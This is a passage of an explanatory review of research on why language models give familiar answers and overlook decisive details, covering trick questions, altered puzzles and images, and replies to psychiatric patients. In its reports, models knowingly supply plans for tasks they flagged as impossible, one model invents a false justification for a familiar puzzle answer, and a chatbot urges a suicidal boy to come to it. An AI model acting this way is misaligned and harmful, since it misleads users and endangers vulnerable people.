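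The experiment shows that a model can make these errors even when every training statement is true and the rarer facts appear many times. Unlike a fact that appears only once, an overshadowed fact may be common, but the model still replaces it with something more common.

The length effect suggests that models are most likely to miss a decisive word when the prompt is long. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat in a box may be alive or dead. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about putting a dead cat in the box, it correctly gave the cat a 0% chance of being alive. When they used a longer description of the box that still began with "a dead cat", it answered 50%, the usual answer for a cat that starts out alive. This is a single example, and the longer prompt also resembled the original thought experiment more closely.

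The finding that larger models do worse is harder to apply to current chatbots. The largest models in the experiment came from different families than the smallest, so size was not the only difference. On the car-wash question, the newest models mostly choose driving, and in Li and colleagues' tests the preference for walking did not grow steadily with model size.

Zhang and colleagues explain overshadowing as a side effect of generalization, in which a model that learns a common pattern well applies it too widely. They support this by deriving an upper limit on the model's error for popular statements, which falls as those statements become more numerous. But the limit covers only popular statements, so it doesn't prove that the model must do worse on rare ones.

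#### Subtracting the usual answer

Their remedy changes how the software picks the next token. It masks parts of the prompt in turn to find words that the model is neglecting. It then compares each candidate token's probability under the full prompt, $X$, with its probability under the masked prompt, $X'$, and scores the token by the difference in logarithms:

$$\log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X')$$

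The winner is the token whose probability the neglected words raise the most. With the invented numbers for the car wash, the method would choose driving:

| Answer | Probability with "car wash" | Probability with the words masked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Drive | 0.34 | 0.01 | 34 |

The subtraction can also go too far, because it removes what is usual entirely. Suppose a user only wants a gift card from the car wash, and the model rightly gives walking a probability of 0.95. Driving still has the higher ratio, at 5 compared with 0.96 for walking. The method therefore depends on first detecting correctly which words the model has neglected.

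In tests on two models with 7 billion weights, the method beat the alternatives. It raised Llama 2's accuracy from 28.8% to 41.9% at completing proverbs with an unusual last word, such as "thoughts" instead of "words" after "Action speaks louder than". On questions whose accompanying text conflicted with the model's stored knowledge, accuracy rose from 8.5% to 26.8%. The model was still wrong more often than right on both tasks. Picking the most consistent of several answers lowered Llama 2's accuracy on the artificial statements from 20.8% to 16.4%, probably because the common answer also dominates repeated samples.

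### A theory of two competing paths

Hu and colleagues describe the same competition mathematically. In their model, a prompt activates a "key", a cue such as "50 meters" or "car wash". The key leads to a "task", such as choosing transportation by distance, and the task leads to an answer. A correct path from prompt to answer competes with a shortcut that is more frequent in the training text.

They distinguish two ways a model can go wrong. It can pick the wrong key, as when it responds to the distance rather than the car wash. It can also retrieve the wrong association. In one of their examples, the model must choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who did not formulate special relativity. The phrase "special relativity" may lead it to choose Einstein despite the "not".

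Their Theorem 3.4 compares the probability of the shortcut answer with that of the correct answer. In simplified notation, it reads

$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut answer})}{P(\text{correct answer})} \gtrsim \frac{f_s}{f_c} \cdot \frac{q_s}{q_c} \gtrsim 1$$

Here $f_s$ and $f_c$ are the frequencies of the shortcut path and the correct path in the training text, and $q_s$ and $q_c$ are the probabilities that the two paths give to their own answers. The theory assumes that $q_s$ is at least as large as $q_c$, so if the shortcut path is 99 times as frequent as the correct path, the wrong answer is at least about 99 times as probable as the correct one.

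The theorem assumes that models neglect decisive details, so it doesn't explain why they do. Under Assumption 3.1, once the two keys are active, the rest of the prompt doesn't change their relative probability. Assumption 3.2 is the same assumption for the tasks. In the odds example, this means giving "car wash" a weight of 1. A shortcut is by definition the more frequent path, so the conclusion follows almost immediately. The assumption is also too strong for the models Li and colleagues measured, since the car wash shifted the odds in all of them.

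Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption describes a special case, in which the two cues rarely appeared together in training. They also offer a more realistic version, in which the prompt can multiply or divide the weight of each path by at most some factor $B$. The prompt can then change the odds by a factor of at most $B^2$, so the odds in favor of the shortcut are at least its frequency advantage divided by $B^2$. If the advantage is 99 and $B^2$ is 50, the result is 1.98, the same odds as in the car-wash example. If $B^2$ is 1,000, the result is about 0.1, and the formula no longer guarantees that the model favors the shortcut. Under this version, the model errs whenever the shortcut's frequency advantage exceeds $B^2$. But nobody has measured $B$, and the companies behind the tested models don't publish the training text needed to calculate the frequency advantage.

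#### Known facts and famous names

The experiment with pairs of similar scientists is better evidence than the theorem. For each pair, the researchers also asked the model two yes-or-no questions in separate conversations. For example, if the model had to choose whether Edward Witten or Albert Einstein fit the description of a scientist who never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, they also asked it whether Witten had received the prize and whether Einstein had.

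Claude Sonnet 4.6, on its lower reasoning setting, answered both questions correctly for 76% of the pairs. It still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases, which made up 61% of all its errors. Across the eight combinations of model and setting, 36% to 80% of errors occurred despite two correct answers, and at most 5.5% occurred with two wrong answers. These figures somewhat overstate what the models knew, because tossing a coin for each question would give two correct answers a quarter of the time, but luck can hardly account for such a large share.

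If frequency in the training text drives the errors, one might expect models to favor the more famous scientist. Hu and colleagues tested this with a fame score that combined the length of each person's Wikipedia page, its number of views and its number of external links. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of the questions. In all eight settings, models made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest:

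| Model and setting | Error rate when the wrong candidate is more famous | Error rate otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, lower reasoning | 17.4% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 chat | 34.7% | 41.3% |
| GPT-5.2, higher reasoning | 8.2% | 13.5% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is a link between a person and a particular attribute, such as an award or a university, rather than a general preference for famous names. They may be right, but they didn't measure the strength of any such link. Fame could also make a model more likely to pick a name while making that name easier to rule out, since a model is more likely to know that Einstein won the Nobel Prize than to know which awards an obscure chemist won. Consistent with this, the model did worse in all eight settings when it lacked the fact that ruled out the wrong candidate than when it lacked the fact about the right one.

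A better test would count how often each scientist appears with the relevant attribute in a public collection of training text. Zhang and colleagues did something similar with OLMo, a model whose training data is public, and found that more frequent knowledge tended to overshadow less frequent knowledge.

### How post-training can narrow the answers

Post-training can turn a model's moderate preference for the typical answer into near certainty. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this effect to the people who rate answers during training. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters give typical text higher ratings for this reason, training will make that text more probable.

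The researchers looked for this typicality bias in HelpSteer, a collection of responses that people had rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. Raters tended to give the higher helpfulness rating to the response that a base model assigned a higher probability. But equally correct responses can still differ in quality, and some typical responses may have been rated more helpful because they were clearer.

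*Verbalized Sampling* models the reward as an answer's true usefulness, $r_{\text{true}}$, plus a bonus of $\alpha$ times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 and 0.65 with two different base models. Training that maximizes this reward leads to

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma} \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

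where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model close to the base model. Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which exaggerates existing preferences. Suppose two equally useful answers have probabilities of 66% and 34%, and $\gamma$ is 5. The odds of 1.98 become $1.98^5 \approx 30$, and the first answer's probability rises to 97%.

Typicality bias explains why a chatbot asked repeatedly for a joke about coffee may tell the same one five times, since many jokes are about equally good. It explains the car-wash error less well, because "walk" and "drive" are not equally useful. A rater who notices the problem will reward "drive", and the exponential term will then favor "drive" over the typical answer. Typicality bias would make the error worse mainly when raters also overlook the decisive detail.

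The proposed remedy is to ask the model for several answers with their probabilities. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the technique works about as well as asking for all the answers, or slightly worse. Either request might produce "drive" among the answers, but the user would still have to recognize it as the right one.

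Post-training doesn't always narrow a model's answers. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), some models' answers vary more than the text they are supposed to match, and training on examples can correct both too much and too little variety.

#### Defaults that models share

When a model keeps giving one answer, it may have lost the ability to produce the others or just be more likely to give that one. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (Hou and Tang, 2026) distinguished between these possibilities using puzzles with two to six correct solutions. In the simplest puzzles, the model had to match five items to five values while avoiding a list of forbidden matches. Six open-weight models attempted each puzzle 32 times.

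Every model strongly favored one solution, and different models often favored the same one. On the matching puzzles, any two models shared a favorite 63% to 91% of the time, compared with about 30% if one of them had chosen at random. But when the researchers added facts that left only one solution, the models nearly always found it, even if they had rarely chosen it before.

The order of the text largely determined these favorites. They were not the most common answers in the world, since the puzzles were artificial and every solution was equally correct. The models chose much as a search would if it filled in the most constrained item first and tried values in the order listed. When the prompt listed the values in reverse order, the solution that such a search would then reach became 42 to 49 percentage points more common in the three models tested. Shuffling the prompt also made the answers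 much more varied, while telling the models to choose at random had little effect.

Hou and Tang couldn't determine which stage of training produces such favorites. In the one model they followed through post-training, the favorites were already strong before preference training, so typicality bias can't be the only cause.

The added facts almost always changed the model's answer in these puzzles, whereas "car wash" often doesn't. A likely reason is that the puzzles include explicit constraints and an instruction to check them, while in the car-wash question the model has to infer that there is a constraint.

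### Generic statements and their exceptions

People also rely on what is usual. "Birds fly" is a generic, a generalization that allows exceptions. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies, but should drop that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic because, unlike in ordinary deduction, adding a fact can remove a conclusion.

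Whether people accept a generic depends on more than whether it is true of the majority. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) points out that "Canadians are right-handed" sounds false although most Canadians are. People accept "ducks lay eggs" although only female ducks do. A model that learns from such sentences therefore learns what people consider characteristic of a kind, which can differ from what is most common.

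Kirkpatrick and Sterken tested 28 models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, on 20 patterns of reasoning with generics. In the penguin pattern, the prompt states that birds fly, penguins don't, all penguins are birds, and Tweety is a penguin. The correct conclusion is that Tweety doesn't fly, because the more specific rule takes precedence. On the 15 least controversial patterns, which include this one, Claude 3 Opus was right 96.5% of the time, but several models did no better than guessing. The best of these models could therefore let an exception override a default when the prompt stated both. The car-wash question is harder in this respect because it states neither the default nor the exception.

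Many models had trouble distinguishing a generic statement, such as "cats are cute", from a universal one, such as "all cats are cute". Asked whether "Chuck is cute" follows deductively from "cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat", a model should answer no, because some cats might not be cute. It should answer yes if the premise is "all cats are cute". On average, the 28 models answered "yes" to questions of this form about 75% of the time in both cases. They may have treated "cats" as "all cats", or they may just have tended to say yes.

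Asking for step-by-step reasoning often lowered accuracy. Among models that scored above 75% without it, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, although one version of GPT-4o gained 17. The reasoning led some models to treat a single exception as a refutation of the generic. Reasoning seems to help when it brings out a neglected detail, as in Jo's experiment, and to hurt when it leads the model to treat a rule about what is normal as if it had to hold without exception.

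The researchers compared the models' answers with the judgments of experts rather than those of ordinary people, who don't always agree with the experts either. If dogs are hairy and have four legs, and Fido is a three-legged dog, the experts conclude that Fido is still hairy. Psychologists have found that people often resist such conclusions about an individual that is already an exception to one rule. Patients with habits confabulation make the opposite error, describing a usual day when asked about a particular one.

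Models can give a detail too much weight as well as too little. In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?* (2024), models agreed less often that birds fly after reading that penguins do not, although the general claim allows for exceptions like penguins. Agreement also fell, though less, after examples that fit the claim, and even after random examples. Li and colleagues similarly found that models giving practical advice sometimes acted on a requirement that didn't apply.

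## Tests that change one detail of a familiar case

Researchers test whether a model notices a decisive detail by taking a question with a well-known answer and changing it just enough to change the answer. A model that still gives the familiar answer has probably missed the change, but it may instead lack the knowledge that makes the change matter, or be unable to solve that kind of problem in any form. The better experiments rule out these other explanations by also asking the original question and testing the necessary knowledge separately.

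In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) used a follow-up question to check whether a model could supply the correct fact. One of their questions asks which artist designed the Sagrada Família, "located in Madrid". If a model answered "Antoni Gaudí" without objecting, they reset it and asked where the church is. They counted the first answer as a case of the illusion only if the model now answered Barcelona. A version of GPT-3 accepted the false detail in 72% of 50 such questions but gave the correct fact when asked directly. GPT-4 handled 88% of the questions correctly.

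### Old solutions to new problems

A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake after 48 days. When did it cover half the lake? Many people answer 24 days, but the right answer is 47. Psychologists use questions like this in the cognitive reflection test to see whether people check an answer that comes to mind easily. Hagendorff and colleagues prepared 150 new problems of this and two related types. GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to 80% of them, whereas GPT-4 got 96% right.

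Seven worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-3's accuracy on the doubling problems from 12% to 92%, but a model can solve all of these problems just by learning to subtract one from the total time.

That rule fails if the quantity grows by a fixed amount each day. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?*, made this change while keeping the wording nearly the same. Half the total time, the classic wrong answer, then becomes the right one. Five models, including GPT-4, solved 86.8% of the original problems but only 12.5% of the altered ones, even though the prompt told them to think step by step. Two other changes had similar effects:

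| Original problem | Altered problem | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of two items that add up | Distances along two routes that share a stretch | 99.1% | 1.5% |
| People working together | People walking together | 73.3% | 27.5% |
| Daily doubling | Fixed daily increase | 86.8% | 12.5% |

The shared stretch makes the first problem harder, so some drop in accuracy is unsurprising. But in 95.9% of their errors on it, the models added the distances, which is how to solve the original problem.

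Ma and colleagues also tried changing only the numbers. This lowered the five models' accuracy too, but made no significant difference to the accuracy of o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. When the principle changed instead, o1-preview solved 10.0% of the problems. In 82.5% of its errors, it gave the answer to the original problem. It could evidently redo a familiar calculation with new numbers, but it often failed to use a different one when the problem required it.

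Models make the same kind of error on logic puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 149 altered versions of 25 well-known puzzles. In one, a man who must measure out 4 liters of water to escape already has a jug containing exactly 4 liters, so he doesn't need to pour anything. The leading models solved nearly all of the original puzzles. On the altered ones, OpenAI's o3 did best with 59.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 54.4%. GPT-4o scored 29.5%, and five small open-weight models scored between 22.1% and 49.7%.

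In another puzzle, a condemned man must choose between a room full of fire, a room full of trained shooters and a room full of lions. In the classic version, the lions have not eaten for years, so they must be dead. In the altered version, they have not eaten for three days. One model still chose the lions and, to justify the usual answer, falsely claimed that after three days they would be dead or too weak to be dangerous.

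### Pictures of familiar things

Models that accept images make similar mistakes when they count. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, gave animals an extra leg, added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and added or removed rows on game boards. The five models they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers would have been correct for the familiar version. Their accuracy was lowest on the animals, at 2.12%.

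The perfect score on unaltered pictures shows that the models recognized a puma and knew how many legs pumas have, but not that they could count the legs, because a model can answer "four" from memory. Some of the errors on altered pictures may therefore be ordinary miscounts. Most changes added or removed one element, so a count off by one could match the familiar number by accident.

Other results suggest that poor counting isn't the whole explanation. When Vo and colleagues removed the background, average accuracy rose to 38.14% and the share of familiar answers fell to 35.12%. This change may have made the details easier to see, but it also hid much of what made the subject recognizable. Writing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by 4.49 percentage points.

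The researchers also looked inside LLaVA-OneVision, a small open-weight model. A simple classifier that used only the output of the model's image-processing component could tell four-legged from five-legged mammals 95.26% of the time. The complete model was right 49.71% of the time, no better than chance, and answered "4" for 99.43% of the five-legged animals. The information about the extra leg was apparently available but did not affect the answer. However, the classifier might have detected traces of the image editing rather than the extra leg. The complete model was also poor at telling four plain rectangles from five, with an accuracy of 65.52%.

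The typical case can come from the image itself rather than the training data. In one test, Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of dots or tally marks per cell followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models counted the contents of that cell correctly only 22.44% of the time, and 56.02% of their wrong answers were the number the pattern predicted. The researchers had invented the grids, so the models could not have memorized these answers, but the surrounding cells were enough to suggest them.

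### Errors despite the right facts

The experiment by Hu and colleagues with similar scientists includes the most thorough check of what the models know, because the researchers also asked about the decisive fact separately for each scientist. The table gives the results for all eight combinations of model and setting. Except in the last column, the prompt contained only the names and the description.

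| Model and setting | Errors, all questions | Errors when both facts were known | Share of errors with both facts known | Errors with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, lower reasoning | 23.9% | 19.0% | 61% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, higher reasoning | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45% | 0% |
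| Gemini 3.1 Pro, lower reasoning | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, higher reasoning | 3.2% | 2.6% | 80% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, lower reasoning | 11.8% | 7.9% | 58% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, higher reasoning | 10.3% | 6.3% | 53% | 0% |

The fourth column can be misleading. Gemini looks worst there because it had learned both facts for more than 97% of the questions, so nearly all of its few errors had to fall into that group. The third column is the better measure of how often a model fails to use facts it has learned. Gemini was also used to help write the questions, which may have given it an advantage over the other models.

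The errors nearly disappear with profiles, so the difficulty seems to lie in recalling the decisive fact while choosing between the names. All eight settings failed on ten of the questions, including one that required telling the chemists Jennifer Doudna and Frances Arnold apart by an award. In an extension with 500 questions on each topic, GPT-5.2 was also wrong on 7.2% of the questions about athletes, 9.6% of those about musicians and 17.4% of those about buildings.

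Hu and colleagues also created 500 everyday questions like the car-wash one. They had GPT turn pairs of commonly associated words into situations where the obvious choice would not work. In one, a mechanic is waiting at a ramp to watch a tractor's drive belt under load, and the user asks whether to bring the tractor or walk over without it. DeepSeek's chat model chose wrongly in 36.4% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 16.2%, GPT-5.2 in 8.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 3.6%.

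At least one of the four models was wrong on 211 of these questions. Failures were most common on questions where someone had to test a working machine (59%) and much rarer on questions where a label had to stay attached to its container (12%). There was no separate test of the facts behind these questions, but most of the questions depend on facts that the models would almost certainly get right if asked directly, such as that a mechanic can't inspect a tractor that isn't there.

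### Noticing a problem and carrying on

Wu and colleagues used tasks that can't succeed, such as using a lighter 50 meters underwater, refueling a battery-electric car at a gas station, or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Each request contained numbers that could prompt a calculation. The right response was to point out the problem instead of supplying a plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, responding correctly to 54.8% of 1,145 requests. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%, and eight models scored below 30%. The models did worse on requests that contained more numbers.

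Some models mentioned the problem and then supplied the plan anyway. GLM-5.1 did so in at most 62% of the cases in which it recognized the trap, since it knowingly went along with 44.0% of all requests and refused 27.1% for the right reason. Wu and colleagues report a rate of 86.2%, but their calculation leaves out the cases in which the model recognized the trap and refused. The same correction lowers the rate for Claude Opus 4.7 from 53.1% to at most 20%.

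People who fall for the Moses question don't notice anything wrong, so a model that mentions the decisive detail and then ignores it in its recommendation is not showing a semantic illusion in the usual sense. The model may have learned to be agreeable, or the calculation may dominate the rest of its answer.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

Every task in that test is impossible, so a model that questions every request could do well on it. The car-wash question has a similar weakness, because a model that always recommends driving gets it right without accounting for where the car needs to be.

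Li and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of scenarios. In one version of each, an unstated constraint rules out the obvious choice, and in the other, a small edit removes the constraint. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for example, makes an object light enough to carry. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the model takes the constraint into account when it applies, and $p_R$ the probability that it acts as if the constraint applied when it doesn't. The model's selectivity is

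$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A model that recommends driving to the car wash whether the user wants to wash a car or buy a gift card has $p_A = 1$ and $p_R = 1$, so its selectivity is 0.

| Model | Acts on a constraint that applies | Acts on a constraint that is absent | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
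| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models in the experiment acted on absent constraints more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score when the constraint applied, but in 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually made the same choice after the constraint was removed. A ranking based only on cases where the constraint applied would place it above DeepSeek V4 Pro.

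Li and colleagues also ran a broader test without such closely matched pairs. Models still most often missed the car-wash type of constraint, where something has to be present at the destination. On those questions, 14 models were right 61.5% of the time on average. On the other four types of constraint, such as a service that a shop doesn't offer, their accuracy ranged from 81.7% to 93.3%.

Paired questions also help researchers judge remedies. One change to the prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine percentage points on the broader test but did not improve its selectivity on the pairs. A prompt helped in only one of the 12 comparisons that the researchers planned in advance. Wu and colleagues report large gains from telling models to check first whether a task is feasible, but since all their tasks were impossible, they can't tell whether the models became better at judging feasibility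 or just more likely to treat any task as impossible.

### The effect of reasoning

More reasoning usually helps on altered questions, but not reliably. It cut DeepSeek's error rate on the questions about scientists by more than two-thirds but barely changed GPT-5.2's. On the altered puzzles, o3 solved 48 that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 missed. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues treat this as a comparison between a model that reasons and one that doesn't, but the two models also differ in other ways. Similar comparisons for Google's and Anthropic's models showed gains of only 10 and 8 percentage points.

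On the altered pictures, accuracy rose as models wrote more reasoning, peaked at about 40%, and then fell. The fall doesn't prove that thinking for too long causes errors, because a model may write more about pictures it finds difficult. O3 often wrote no reasoning, which Vo and colleagues attribute to overconfidence in what it already knew. O4-mini did better the longer it used tools to crop and enlarge the picture, but it used them for fewer than a third of the questions.

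The content of a model's reasoning seems to matter more than the length of its response. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tests Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car-wash question with the instruction that had worked best for Jo, which was to set out the situation, task, action and result. With this instruction alone, the model chose driving in all 100 trials of a final check. When the instruction was part of a longer prompt of the kind used in commercial products, it chose driving in 6 of 20 trials with one prompt and in none of 20 with another.

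The 20 trials with the first of those longer prompts also show that a model's answer can be only loosely connected to its stated reasons. Seven responses mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of these recommended driving. Four other responses recommended driving without mentioning this requirement.

Requiring a model to follow a fixed procedure may not help much. Wu and colleagues tried three instructions. An open-ended one to check feasibility worked best, and one that required an explicit verdict on feasibility before anything else worked least well. They suggest that models sometimes wrote the verdict as a formality and then answered without using it.

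### How people compare

People also miss altered details. Hagendorff and colleagues gave their questions to 500 people and excluded 45 who admitted using a language model or another outside source. The rest gave the expected wrong answer to 64% of the semantic illusions and got 26% right. The researchers describe checking whether the models knew the relevant facts, but they describe no such check for people, so some people may not have known them. On the reflection problems, people were right 38% of the time. GPT-4 did far better than people on both the semantic illusions and the reflection problems.

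People also often stick to a familiar method. In Abraham Luchins's water-jar experiments of the 1940s, people who had practiced a three-jar method often kept using it on later problems that had a much shorter solution. A model makes a similar error when it works through the usual steps of a jug puzzle even though one jug already holds the right amount.

But people seem to cope better than models when a change makes a famous problem simpler. Ma and colleagues tested only five people, all researchers from the same laboratory, who each answered a different fifth of the problems. These people did better on two of the three kinds of altered problem than on the originals, while the models did much worse on all three. There is further evidence from the altered pictures, where people with limited viewing time scored between about 45% and 96% and counted animal legs almost perfectly after two seconds.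 In the paired scenarios, the human raters were more selective than nine of the ten models, but their ratings had also determined which scenarios were included, which inflates their score.

One possible reason for the difference is that most people have never memorized the solutions to dozens of puzzles. Someone who doesn't know the lily-pad problem has no solution to misapply and must work from the text. A model that has learned the problem from many web pages can easily repeat the usual solution without accounting for the changed detail.

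### Are the questions fair?

Some altered questions are poor tests because the expected answer is itself doubtful. In one of the puzzles, a dog crosses a river on a hot, rainy day without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. The classic solution is that the river is frozen, which the heat rules out. The expected answer is that the dog is bald, even though the puzzle mentions its fur. Answering that the river is frozen overlooks the heat, but rejecting both explanations is arguably better than giving the expected answer.

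In other cases, the change looks like a typing error. Another puzzle is to find the probability of a head-on collision among three ants that start at the corners of a triangle and "randomly pick the clockwise direction". The intended answer is zero, since they all go the same way. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered 3/4, which is right if each ant picks its direction at random. One model wrote that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", so it had detected the odd wording and made a sensible guess about what it meant. The most helpful reply would have given the answer for both readings.

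Hagendorff and colleagues note that people routinely overlook each other's small mistakes in conversation. A listener who corrected every one would be tiresome. Someone who asks who designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid probably wants the architect's name, even though the church is in Barcelona. This can excuse a model for ignoring slips that don't affect the answer, but not for failing the car-wash question, where a charitable reader would assume that the user wants a clean car.

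Selecting questions carefully can deal with much of this. Li and colleagues had five people judge each version of 141 candidate scenarios and kept a scenario only if at least four of them agreed on the right action. They also had other people check that the edit changed only the intended fact. One hundred scenarios passed. Ambiguous wording is unlikely to explain the remaining errors, which are still frequent for some models.

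A language model used to grade these tests can make the same error they are designed to detect. When Li and colleagues told a model judge about the constraint, it marked nearly every correct answer wrong in the versions where the constraint no longer applied.

Even when the questions are fair, a model's failure rate on this test is a poor measure of how often users encounter these failures. Wu and colleagues tried each candidate request on a strong model, kept those it failed, and rewrote many of those it passed to make the problem less obvious. Suppose a model fails 10 of 1,000 ordinary requests. A test of only those 10 would show a failure rate of 100%, although the real rate is 1%. Other models would fail a smaller share of the selected requests, but still a larger share than in normal use. The researchers say their test is meant to expose weaknesses, not to measure how common they are.

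### Newer models and new variants

Models have largely stopped making some of the earlier errors. GPT-4 already avoided most of the semantic illusions that had misled GPT-3, and the newest models mostly choose driving when asked the original car-wash question. In the paired scenarios, the five strongest models missed at most 4% of the constraints that applied.

The reason they improved is less clear. Developers may have trained later models on the car-wash question, deliberately or not. GPT-3 improved rapidly when given a few worked examples, which shows that a model may need little exposure to master one type of question. Success on a famous trick question is therefore weak evidence that a model will notice the decisive detail in a new one. To guard against this problem, Li and colleagues fixed their scenarios before testing any model on them, but developers can train future models on the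 published scenarios.

New variants bring the failures back. GPT-5 and Grok 4 did about as badly on the altered pictures as earlier models. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 failed about half of the impossible requests, which the researchers had selected for difficulty. GPT-5.5 did better when a tool lacked a property that the task required, as with a slotted spoon for carrying water, and responded correctly 52.8% of the time, compared with 30.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. Claude did better when a rule excluded a look-alike, such as a photograph of money, with 63.1% correct to GPT-5.5's 46.4%. Both models date from April 2026, and none of these experiments included GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.2.

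## Mistaken assumptions about unusual users and about the model itself

A conversation can be atypical because of who is taking part in it. The user may have a delusion that the model treats as fact. The model also differs from the people who wrote its training data, so a statement that is true of a typical author is often false of the model.

### Answers that suit most people

Garcia, Chua and Brah (2025), in *The Problem of Atypicality in LLM-Powered Psychiatry*, argue that replies suited to most people can harm psychiatric patients. They define two kinds of typicality:

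- **Model-typicality** concerns the output. An output is model-typical if it is representative of the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs. If a model gives "XVI" a probability of 99% as the number of the last King Louis before the French Republic, then "XVI" is model-typical and "XIV" is not.
- **Interpretation-typicality** concerns the reader. A person interprets an output typically, relative to some population, if they take it to mean roughly what most of that population would, including what it implies. Most people read "Do everyone a favour, please" as a polite request. Someone prone to paranoia could read it as a threat, or as a hint that they should kill themselves.

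Most users understand the answer as intended, because the model responds as if a typical person had written the prompt. Garcia and colleagues call the mismatch in other cases the problem of atypicality.

The main example is a patient with undertreated paranoid schizophrenia who writes, "The cartel is after me. What should I do?" The typical reply treats the danger as real and suggests contacting the police or going into hiding. That is good advice for someone a cartel is pursuing, but it may reinforce this patient's delusion. The patient may still be pleased with the reply, so user satisfaction does not show whether it did harm.

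The polite request and the cartel message illustrate different problems. A paranoid reader gives "Do everyone a favour" an unusual meaning, but the patient who is told to call the police understands the advice as anyone would. The model's mistake in that case is assuming that the threat is real. The prompt omits the decisive detail, the patient's illness, just as a user might ask about a trip to a shop without mentioning the sofa they need to bring back.

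The choice of population also matters. Garcia and colleagues use the general population, but the relevant population is the people who send this particular message. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cartel is pursuing 1 adult in 100,000, that 1 in 50,000 has the delusion of being pursued by one, and that both groups are equally likely to tell a chatbot. Two-thirds of the messages would then come from people with the delusion. A model that took this into account would not assume the danger was real, even with no other information about the user. The paper reports no experiments, so it does not show how well models do this.

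### Why truth is not the right standard

Garcia and colleagues raise three objections to the natural remedy of making the model recognize the false belief and respond truthfully. The first, for which they cite Xu and colleagues and Kalai and Vempala, is that models can't avoid falsehoods anyway. This objection is weak because a model can abstain. The second is that a model usually can't tell from a message alone whether the cartel is real.

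The third objection is the strongest. Suppose a patient writes that aliens have chosen them for a mission, and the model correctly identifies this as a delusion. It still has to choose among at least four responses:

- It can acknowledge how much the belief matters to the patient without endorsing it, which helps when trust is fragile or the patient is very distressed.
- It can question the belief, which works better when the patient trusts the therapist or wants help separating delusion from reality.
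- It can steer the conversation elsewhere, which suits a delusion that has little to do with the goals of treatment.
- It can play along, which psychiatrists generally consider harmful.

A flat denial would be true but could still be the wrong choice. Many outputs are questions or requests, which are neither true nor false. Garcia and colleagues mention a boy in Florida who died by suicide after a chatbot playing a fictional character urged him to come home to it. A check for factual errors would not have caught that plea. Such replies are not hallucinations, but like the car-wash error, they can result from giving a typical response to an atypical case.

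### Can the model simply ask?

A psychiatrist also knows little about a new patient at first, and learns more by asking questions. Garcia and colleagues accept that a chatbot's questions could help a great deal, but they point out that people in a crisis may be unable to describe their state of mind, or may not realize which facts matter. A text-only chatbot can't see a tense face, and a long series of questions can make the distress worse.

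Asking will sometimes fail for these reasons, but that doesn't justify giving the typical answer without asking. Some replies also suit both readings of the cartel message. The model can acknowledge that the situation sounds frightening, ask what has happened, and explain how to get urgent help, all without confirming or denying that a cartel is involved.

Training on psychiatric conversations is another possible remedy. Garcia and colleagues expect it to work for well-studied conditions but not for patients they call "atypically atypical". They imagine someone whose paranoia flares up when routines break down. Snow has closed the only nearby store, medication is running low, and the partner who usually calms this person is stranded at work. A chatbot trained on typical cases of anxiety might suggest calling the partner, which could make the person feel more isolated.

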